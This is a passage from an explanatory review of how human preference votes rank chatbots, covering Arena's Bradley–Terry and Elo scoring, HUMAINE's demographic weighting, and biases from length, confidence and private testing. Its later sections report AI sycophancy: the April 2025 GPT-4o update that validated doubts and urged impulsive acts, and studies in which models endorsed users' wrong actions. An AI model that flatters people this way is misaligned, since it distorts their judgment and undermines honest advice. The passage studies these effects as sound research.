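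Results for emotion are just as mixed. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five small models with different combinations of facts about a person, such as age, gender and religion. Adding age raised Mistral's accuracy at naming emotions by 12.9 percentage points, but every combination made Gemma and DeepSeek worse. Across five tasks, the best results usually came from one to three facts, and using all seven made results worse. Some of that pattern may be luck, because there are 35 ways to choose three of the seven facts but only one way to use them all, so groups of three have many more chances to produce a high score.

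Asking a model about a group may work better than asking it to imitate one of the group's members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. Because the question is yes-or-no, the percentage describes the whole distribution of answers. One model's estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, errors grew as the groups became narrower or rarer.

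### Learning from individual raters

Two people of the same age, gender and education can still disagree about a comment. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering sentiment, offensiveness and three other qualities. Some versions of the model were given each rater's age, gender, race and education, and others were given an ID number.

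For new texts rated by people in the training data, the personal details improved predictions a little and the number improved them much more. The number also brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones on texts that people disagreed about. The details mainly helped with raters whose combination of details was unique, so the model was probably using them to recognize individuals. Neither helped with people who weren't in the training data.

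A model can also learn about a rater from a few examples of their answers in the prompt. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) predicted each rater's answers this way and combined them into distributions that were competitive with other methods. This could work well for a company with a fixed panel of raters, but it can't predict the reactions of people whose answers the model hasn't seen.

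### Languages and cultures

The distribution of ratings also depends on whom the researchers ask. Buechel and Hahn mention the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which would please Italian readers and upset French ones. The average across both countries might be neutral. All the GoEmotions raters were native English speakers from India, while the EmoBank raters lived in the UK, the US, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A model that matches one dataset could fail to match the other partly because the raters differ. The same concern applies to choosing a chatbot, since people of different ages don't always prefer the same models.

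The same event can cause different feelings in different places, so translating an English test isn't enough. *CULEMO* (2025) instead provides 400 questions in each of six languages, including Amharic, Arabic and Hindi. Both the emotions people reported and the models' accuracy varied between languages. Models were often more accurate when asked in English with the country named than when asked in the local language, perhaps because they had learned more from English text.

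*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) compares seven languages using 10,962 items and 14 emotions. Models tended to choose high-arousal emotions too often and calm or subdued ones too rarely. Models that answered more consistently across languages did not match each culture better, and sometimes matched it worse. If Italian and French readers feel differently about the same final match, a model that gives the same answer for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

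## How are people's preferences turned into a ranking of models?

Websites such as Arena show people answers from two unnamed models, ask which is better, and use a formula to turn millions of these choices into one score per model. The leading models' scores are so close that the top model would beat its nearest rivals only slightly more than half the time. The order depends on who votes. In HUMAINE, a study of more than 23,000 people in the US and UK, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by almost three places on average.

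### One vote on Arena

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. Suppose a visitor asks how to comfort a friend whose dog has died. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. The site shows answers from two models without naming them.
2. The visitor can send follow-up messages, which go to the same two models.
3. The visitor votes for the better answer. According to LMArena, people can also call a tie or say that neither answer is good enough.
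4. The site reveals the names and draws new models for the next question.

Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a model because they like the company that made it. Arena's *FAQ* says a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the names. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper that introduced the site, argues that visitors' own questions reflect how people really use chatbots.

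Since May 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026), so some votes come from people who didn't set out to compare models. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to its formula. The term for position acts like a few extra points for the left-hand model, and the software estimates how many along with the models' scores.

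A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a public score, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). New and leading models appear more often than others, and the calculation reweights the votes to allow for this. By 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard had 427 models and 9.24 million votes.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The simplest ranking would use each model's share of wins, but that would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving every model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

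P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B has a strength of 2, A wins 60% of the time. Software looks for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable.

This also predicts results for pairs of models that were never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance.

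Arena reports scores on a scale like the one for chess players, known as Elo. The score is R = 400 × log₁₀(strength) plus a constant, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)]

Only the difference between two scores matters. Chess ratings traditionally change after each game, whereas Arena calculates its scores from all the votes together.

The leader on 22 November was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 1,527 in the table published by Arena (2026). Here is how often the formula expects it to win against some of the others:

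| Opponent | Rank | Score | Gap | Expected wins for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | not in the top 15 | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | not in the top 15 | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

A person who compared the first and fifth models on 100 questions would prefer the fifth about 47 times. Even Granite, a small model with 8 billion parameters, should win more than one vote in five. For most people, then, price or speed is a better reason to choose between the top 15 models than their rank.

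The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all the models can be ordered on a single line from weak to strong, but preferences about tone may not fit such an order. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief reply to a warm one, 60% prefer a warm reply to a thorough one, and 60% prefer a thorough reply to a brief one. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the formula gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is 60 to 40.

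### Ties

The original formula doesn't account for ties. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each model. If A wins 45 votes out of 100, B wins 30 and 25 are ties, A's score is 57.5%, which means a gap of 53 Elo points. If you drop the ties instead, A has 60% of the remaining votes and the gap is 70 Elo points.

Arena's real scores shift in the same way. In a table from autumn 2026, the first- and sixth-ranked models were 23 points apart with ties included and 28 points apart without them. Removing ties also left the sixth model with 24% fewer votes. Dropping ties makes the leader look stronger because it discards the cases in which people saw no difference.

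Another solution, which HUMAINE uses, is to predict ties as a third outcome. Let η (eta) be A's advantage over B, and let ν (nu) be a number that is larger for questions on which people often declare a tie. Then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, so that the three probabilities add up to 1.

If η is 0.2 and ν is 0.22, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36% and 10% are ties. If ν is 3.7, A wins 21%, B wins 14% and 65% are ties. A wins about 60% of the votes that aren't ties in both cases, but the second question needs many more votes to show that people prefer A.

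### How certain is a rank?

Arena gives each score a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of which votes happened to come in. The range is narrower for models with more votes. These are the top four models in the autumn table:

| Rank | Score | 95% interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,526 | 1,516–1,536 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1,522 | 1,517–1,527 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
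| 3 | 1,511 | 1,505–1,517 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 1,507 | 1,501–1,513 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

Models with similar scores used to share a rank. Since November 2025, Arena has given every model its own rank and added the rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's

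No other model's interval is entirely above the leader's, so the leader's best rank is 1. Two other models' intervals reach above 1,516, so the leader's worst rank is 3.

Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule counts too many models as tied. The spreads of the first and fourth models both include third place, yet the first model's score interval starts at 1,516 and the fourth's ends at 1,513. It is safer to compare the score intervals directly.

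Detecting a small difference between two models takes many votes. Measuring a 51% win rate to within one percentage point either way would take about 9,600 direct votes between them. Arena needs fewer because votes comparing either model with others also help to rank them.

The intervals cover only this kind of chance variation. If Arena's visitors differ from the people who will use a chatbot, another million votes from the same visitors would measure the visitors' preferences more precisely, but not the preferences of the chatbot's users.

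### How HUMAINE collected its votes

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tried to fix this with HUMAINE by choosing the voters. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, they recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They filled quotas for 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in each country, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons for each group.

Participants chose their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side, with each message going to both. They had to send at least three messages, and the typical conversation had six turns. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. GPT-4o-mini checked for one-word or repetitive messages, and participants had to leave after three warnings, which happened to less than 1.6% of them.

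Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions:

- **Task performance:** how well the model did the task, reasoned and understood
- **Communication style:** its language, tone and personality, and whether the level of detail was right
- **Interaction fluidity:** how smoothly it followed the conversation and adapted to it
- **Trust, ethics and safety:** how reliable, open, ethical and safe it seemed
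- **Overall winner:** which model was better, all things considered

Sending the same messages to both models makes the comparison fairer, because neither model gets an easier conversation, but it also makes the conversation less natural. If someone writes that they have had an awful week, one model might ask what happened while the other suggests a walk. The person's next message has to respond to both, so a model that is good at getting people to open up has less chance to show it.

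Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants and supplied the ones in this study. Prolific benefits commercially from evidence that carefully recruited participants matter. This doesn't invalidate the results, and the team has published the votes so others can check the analysis. Arena also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

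### How HUMAINE allows for who is voting

A 25-year-old Democrat belongs to several of the groups at once. If such people like a model, its appeal could lie in their age, their politics or something else. HUMAINE's statistical model separates these by looking at all the participants together. It works as follows for each of the five questions:

1. It gives every language model a basic skill score.
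2. It gives every language model a small bonus or penalty for each age group, ethnic group and political group.
3. For each comparison, it subtracts one model's basic score from the other's. It then adds the difference between their bonuses for that participant, divided by √3 so that three sets of bonuses don't outweigh the basic scores.
4. It puts the result, η, into the formula with ties and looks for the values that fit the votes best.
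5. It shrinks the bonuses towards zero unless the data show a clear pattern. Prolific's *HUMAINE* compares this to a volume control. If people's votes hardly vary with politics, the volume for politics is turned down, so that a few unusual votes can't produce a large bonus.
6. It weights the bonuses by each group's share of the population in the census.

Here is an invented example with age as the only difference. Model A has a basic score of 0.3 and Model B has 0.2. Among people over 55, A has a penalty of 0.2 and B a bonus of 0.1. Then

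η = (0.3 − 0.2) + (−0.2 − 0.1) / √3 = −0.07

With ν at 0.22, A wins 42% of the votes from this group and B wins 48%. If the bonuses have the opposite signs for people under 35, η is 0.27, and A wins 57% to B's 33%. In a country with more older people, the two models would therefore score closer together, and their order could reverse.

A model's final score is its expected total points from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, with a tie counting as half a point.

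The census weights correct the size of each group but not its make-up. People over 55 who do paid studies online may be more comfortable with computers than others their age, which weighting by age can't correct. The statistical model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add together. When Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates, it worked well for age and politics in the US but less well for ethnicity and politics in the UK, though one of the UK combinations had only 26 observations.

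### What HUMAINE found

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) came second. Mistral's Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 were close behind, and many of the lower-ranked models were too similar to separate. At the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 13th on the HELM benchmarks.

Age mattered most. The table shows how far a model's rank in one group was from its overall rank, on average.

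| Groups | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium shows the pattern most clearly. It came first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

Some of these differences may come from topic rather than taste, because participants chose what to talk about, and older and younger people may have chosen differently. For example, if Magistral were better at discussing films than medicine, and older people talked about medicine more, it could do worse with them even if everyone had the same preferences. Giving people of all ages the same topics would help separate the two explanations.

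The five questions also differed in how often people chose a winner. People declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Those aged 55 and over declared a tie on the overall winner slightly more often (12.5%) than those under 35 (9.7%).

The 65% doesn't show that the models were equally trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that the models have become similarly safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. A request for a pasta recipe, for example, reveals little about a model's ethics. The researchers recommend testing such qualities with specially designed scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

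The same problem affects emotion. None of the five questions is about empathy, which Petrova and colleagues list among the qualities they may have missed. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information and 10.5% as requests for personal advice. Many of the votes are therefore probably weak evidence of how a model treats someone who is upset.

### Why groups can differ when individuals are unpredictable

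Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Rankings can still differ between groups because the models' scores are so close.

A small shared preference can change a leaderboard a lot, even though most individual votes stay the same. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons in the general population and 52% in one group. The difference barely helps predict how any one member of the group will vote. But it corresponds to 14 Elo points, and on Arena in November, 14 points separated third place from eleventh.

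Differences between countries were about this size. According to Prolific, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US on average, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. A company choosing a chatbot for British customers has some reason to look at the British ranking, but most customers probably wouldn't notice a difference of four places.

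Prolific also tried to predict individual votes from the content of the conversations. With its best methods, it predicted the winner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding details about the voter didn't help. The votes it failed to predict could reflect real preferences that the methods didn't capture, or people might choose differently on another day. Prolific plans to test this by giving the same people the same comparisons twice.

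### HUMAINE's later results

HUMAINE has added models since the original study, whose models date from 2025. By July 2026 it had 54, according to *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026), an article on Prolific's website. Three Google models led, followed by other recent models such as Claude Fable 5. That list is already out of date because it predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.

The three GPT-5.6 models had strong results on coding and security tests but ranked 27th, 36th and 38th. The older GPT-5.2 Chat, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation, ranked 11th, and GPT-5 ranked 42nd. Participants liked the GPT-5.6 models' directness when the models won, but often complained that the answers were too brief or lacked warmth when they lost.

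GPT-5 also ranked low in FACET's emotional conversations. A model judged those, so HUMAINE's human votes are useful supporting evidence. But fewer than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for technical help, where GPT-5 would have had the best chance of standing out.

Arena and HUMAINE sometimes disagree. In HUMAINE, GPT-4.1 was roughly level with the 27th model and well ahead of o3, which came 40th. On Arena in November 2026, o3 was 119th and GPT-4.1 was 152nd. Magistral Medium is a more extreme case:

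| Model | HUMAINE, 28 models | Arena, November 2026, 427 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | first | 95th |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | second | 177th |
| Grok 3 | in the group behind them | 158th |
| Grok 4 | in the group behind them | 160th |
| Magistral Medium | in the group behind them | 293rd |

The low ranks on Arena are expected for models from 2025, but Magistral is more than 100 places below the others. Different voters and topics, longer conversations and Arena's corrections for answer style could contribute. The models may also have run with different settings. The published rankings can't show which of these matters most, so a high place on one of these leaderboards is weak evidence that a model will do well with a different group of users.

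### Choosing between two answers or rating each one

Prolific asked people to choose between models because it considers this more reliable than asking for a score from 1 to 5. The main advantage is that choices avoid differences in how people use a scale. Suppose one reader rates the warmth of two replies 5 and 4, and a stricter reader rates the same replies 3 and 2. Both would choose the first reply as warmer. But if the first reader had rated only the colder reply and the stricter reader only the warmer one, the colder reply would have scored higher, 4 to 3.

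Even experts can disagree when they score answers on a scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists scored answers about mental health using the same written criteria. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, is 1 if raters give identical scores and about 0 if their scores for the same answer are no more alike than their scores for different answers. The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation was between 0.087 and 0.295, and was lowest for answers about suicide and self-harm.

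Asking the psychiatrists to choose between two answers would remove the effect of any difference in how strict they are, but they could still disagree about what helps a suicidal person. The same answer might also help one person and harm another. HUMAINE used rating scales in a pilot study and choices in the main one, but the two studies had different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is more reliable.

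A choice also leaves out information that matters a lot for emotion and tone:

- **How good the answers are.** If two replies to a grieving person are both cold, one of them can still win. Arena's option to reject both helps, but the Bradley–Terry model has no score that means "good enough". Adding 100 points to every model changes none of its predictions, so the scores can't show whether chatbots in general are becoming kinder.
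- **What was wrong with the loser.** A reply can be too distant or too familiar. A scale from "cold" to "overfamiliar", with the ideal in the middle, would show which. A vote for the other reply would not.
- **How much better the winner is.** A narrow preference and a strong one both count as one win.

Ratings are also easier to compare with word norms, because the norms use the same scales. If a language model chose the more pleasant word in each of thousands of pairs, such as *funeral* and *traffic*, the Bradley–Terry model would turn those choices into scores with meaningful distances between them. But the scores would have no fixed neutral point, so they couldn't show whether the language model treats *traffic* as pleasant or unpleasant.

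Neither method guarantees that separate questions measure separate things. In HUMAINE's pilot, 514 Americans talked to six models about everyday tasks, such as planning meals, and rated them on 30 scales. The ratings for completing the task and for reasoning were too closely related for the analysis to separate, so the main study has only four specific questions.

Those four still overlap a lot. One underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in people's answers to the five questions in the main study. Prolific calls this a halo effect, in which people decide which model they like and then favour it on everything. It also suggests that this 65% explains why its predictions don't exceed 66% accuracy. The two figures are more likely to be close by coincidence, because they have different baselines: guessing gives 50% accuracy, while a factor that explained nothing would account for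 0% of the variation.

The separate questions do carry some information, though. Bhatia reports that in 199 conversations comparing two of the GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol, Terra got 74% of the decisive votes on task performance but 61% on communication style. But the style question combines tone with the amount of detail, so a vote on it can't show which of the two a person had in mind. A test of emotional conversations would need a separate question about tone.

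Researchers can also combine the two methods by asking people to choose and then rate. HUMAINE partly does this by asking how likely people are to use the winner again, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 when the winner was at least as good on nearly everything, and 4.27 when people chose a model despite preferring the other one on at least one question. Either kind of choice counts as one win on the leaderboard. The difference in ratings is small, and the published averages cover only winners, so they don't show whether people would have been happy with the loser too.

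## What can distort human preference ratings?

A model can win people's votes without giving better answers. A company can test many versions of a model and publish only the luckiest score, and voters tend to favour answers that are long, confident or flattering. Researchers can measure several of these effects and correct for some. Flattery is especially hard to deal with, because people still rate a flattering chatbot highly after three weeks of use.

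### Self-chosen voters

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its voters are whoever happens to visit. In a hypothetical example, a model wins 60% of the votes from programmers and 45% from everyone else. If 70% of the voters are programmers, the model wins 55.5% of all votes. But if only 10% of its eventual users are programmers, it would win 46.5% of their votes overall.

HUMAINE's quotas would not correct for this, because they don't cover occupation. Petrova and colleagues also object that Arena's visitors often vote after very little interaction with the models.

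### Publishing the best of many versions

Before releasing a model, a company can test several versions of it on Arena under other names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private tests run between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 versions on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

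Picking the highest score exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the true score is 1,500, but chance makes each measured score either 1,490 or 1,510 with equal probability. A single version scores 1,500 on average. With two versions, the better score is 1,490 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The average of the better score is therefore

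¼ × 1,490 + ¾ × 1,510 = 1,505

With five versions, it is 1,509.

Real scores can take many values, so the gain keeps growing as more versions are tested. If the chance errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the top score among 10 equally good versions is 1.54s too high on average. With 27 versions it is about 2s too high, and with 50 about 2.25s. A score with a 95% interval of ±20 points has an s of about 10, so the top score among 27 versions would be about 20 points too high. On Arena in November 2026, 20 points separated first place from fifth.

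Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

In its first answer, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This rule doesn't solve the problem, because the company can release whichever version scored highest.

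In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena adds that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the best score helps because of such noise. LMArena also objects to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, because the result depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would vary. The paper by Singh and colleagues also reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

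LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the intervals on the autumn 2026 leaderboard suggest that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high.

The gain shrinks as new votes come in, because luck in testing doesn't carry over to new votes. LMArena therefore promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes, if the company tested more than 10 versions at once. But new votes don't help if the company chose the version that best suits Arena's visitors, because the same kinds of people cast the new votes. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a company can test at once, to three, for example.

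Private tests also let companies see what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

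Both sides have commercial interests in this dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. LMArena says that any company may test private versions, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta advertised its new model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417. The launch text, which Willison reproduces, attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had optimized it for conversation and released a different version for download.

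Arena then added the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". Arena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Its rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

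The visitors who voted did prefer the experimental version's answers, but the ranking misled people because they could not use that version.

### Length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or looks more organized. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind Chatbot Arena, estimates this effect by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. It counts the tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text in each answer. For each feature, the difference between answers A and B is

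z = (A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, z is 0.33, while for answers of 520 and 500 tokens it is only 0.02. The software rescales these differences and puts them into the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[α − β + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄])

Here α and β are the natural logarithms of the two models' strengths, and each g measures how much voters reward one feature. The software finds the strengths and the g values that best fit all the votes.

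Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient (g) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and the rescaled difference in length is 1, the longer answer wins 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point Elo advantage.

The table shows how the correction changed the ranks of some models in August 2024, when models could still share a rank.

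| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that shared sixth place ended up fourth, 11th and 18th.

Correcting for length can also go too far. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the formula could attribute its higher rating to length rather than to the model. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomized experiments. These could show people a long and a short version of the same answer.

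Arena later added emojis and tone to the formula, using a Gemini model to classify tone on five levels. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These added corrections lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's.

A ranking for emotional conversations shouldn't remove the effect of tone, because tone is a large part of the quality of a reply to someone who is grieving. Ignoring cheerfulness makes sense when ranking answers to coding questions. The right tone also depends on the request, which a single value for each tone can't capture. For example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask the chatbot to make fun of them.

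Other rankings make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. Biases like these can also spread through training. *From Lists to Emojis* found that a significant formatting bias could be introduced even when biased data made up less than 1% of the training data.

### Confident answers

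A confident tone can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers cautious and others authoritative. Online workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked about 60 answers of each type themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

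| Tone | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' figure was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for confident ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked few answers, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap for confident answers is too large to be due to sampling chance.

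Other workers rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident.

Asking raters to score accuracy separately may not help much. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though an answer's facts don't depend on the question. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgment of the facts, like the halo effect in HUMAINE. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that separate scores made model judges more accurate but did not significantly improve ratings by online workers. It is probably better to have someone who knows the subject check the facts,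 and to use preference votes for everything else.

### The GPT-4o update

A model is sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them more than it should. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' ratings contributed to sycophancy in a ChatGPT update. The model was trained on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

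Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It later said this was "the wrong call". Users' approval had already helped to shape the model, so relying on it again to justify the release was unlikely to catch a fault it had caused.

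OpenAI's account has no figures from the user test, and the update changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings mattered. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

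### Do people prefer flattery?

Many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots about a personal topic. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

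Flattery can also change how people see a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After eight turns, those who had talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The study measured what people intended to do, and some of them may have been in the right.

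In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattering replies again made them feel more in the right, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

Ordinary chatbots often flatter users too. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

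*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that people may penalize objectivity more than they reward extra praise. Participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47, but their ratings of the flattering chatbots didn't differ significantly from those of a standard one. The objective chatbot made people less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the standard one. Losing confidence in a poorly founded opinion is a benefit, but participants rated the objective chatbot lowest for respect.

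People can recognize flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings for the more and less flattering chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large effect. Leaderboard operators could therefore ask raters about flattery separately and publish the result next to the overall score.

### Ratings after three weeks

Longer studies would solve the problem of flattery if it only pleased people at first. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether its appeal fades by assigning 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

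People who used the flattering chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. Their feeling of being understood grew over time, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The first ratings therefore predicted later ratings of the same kind well.

The ratings were a poor guide to other effects. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and people with the flattering chatbot didn't spend measurably less time with others. But they didn't feel more understood by other people either, so there was no sign that the good feeling carried over into the rest of their lives.

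OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this might therefore miss the problem if satisfaction is measured by how much people like the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found the difference because they also asked people about their lives outside the conversations.

People comparing the same answers can choose differently depending on the question they are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people asked for their immediate preference tended to choose the original model's answers over those of a version trained further. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the further-trained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

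When people are asked may also affect their ratings. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for the next such conversation. The researchers caution that this may not reflect a lasting preference, because people chose immediately afterwards. Asking them again a week later would be a simple way to check.

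### Human and AI labels

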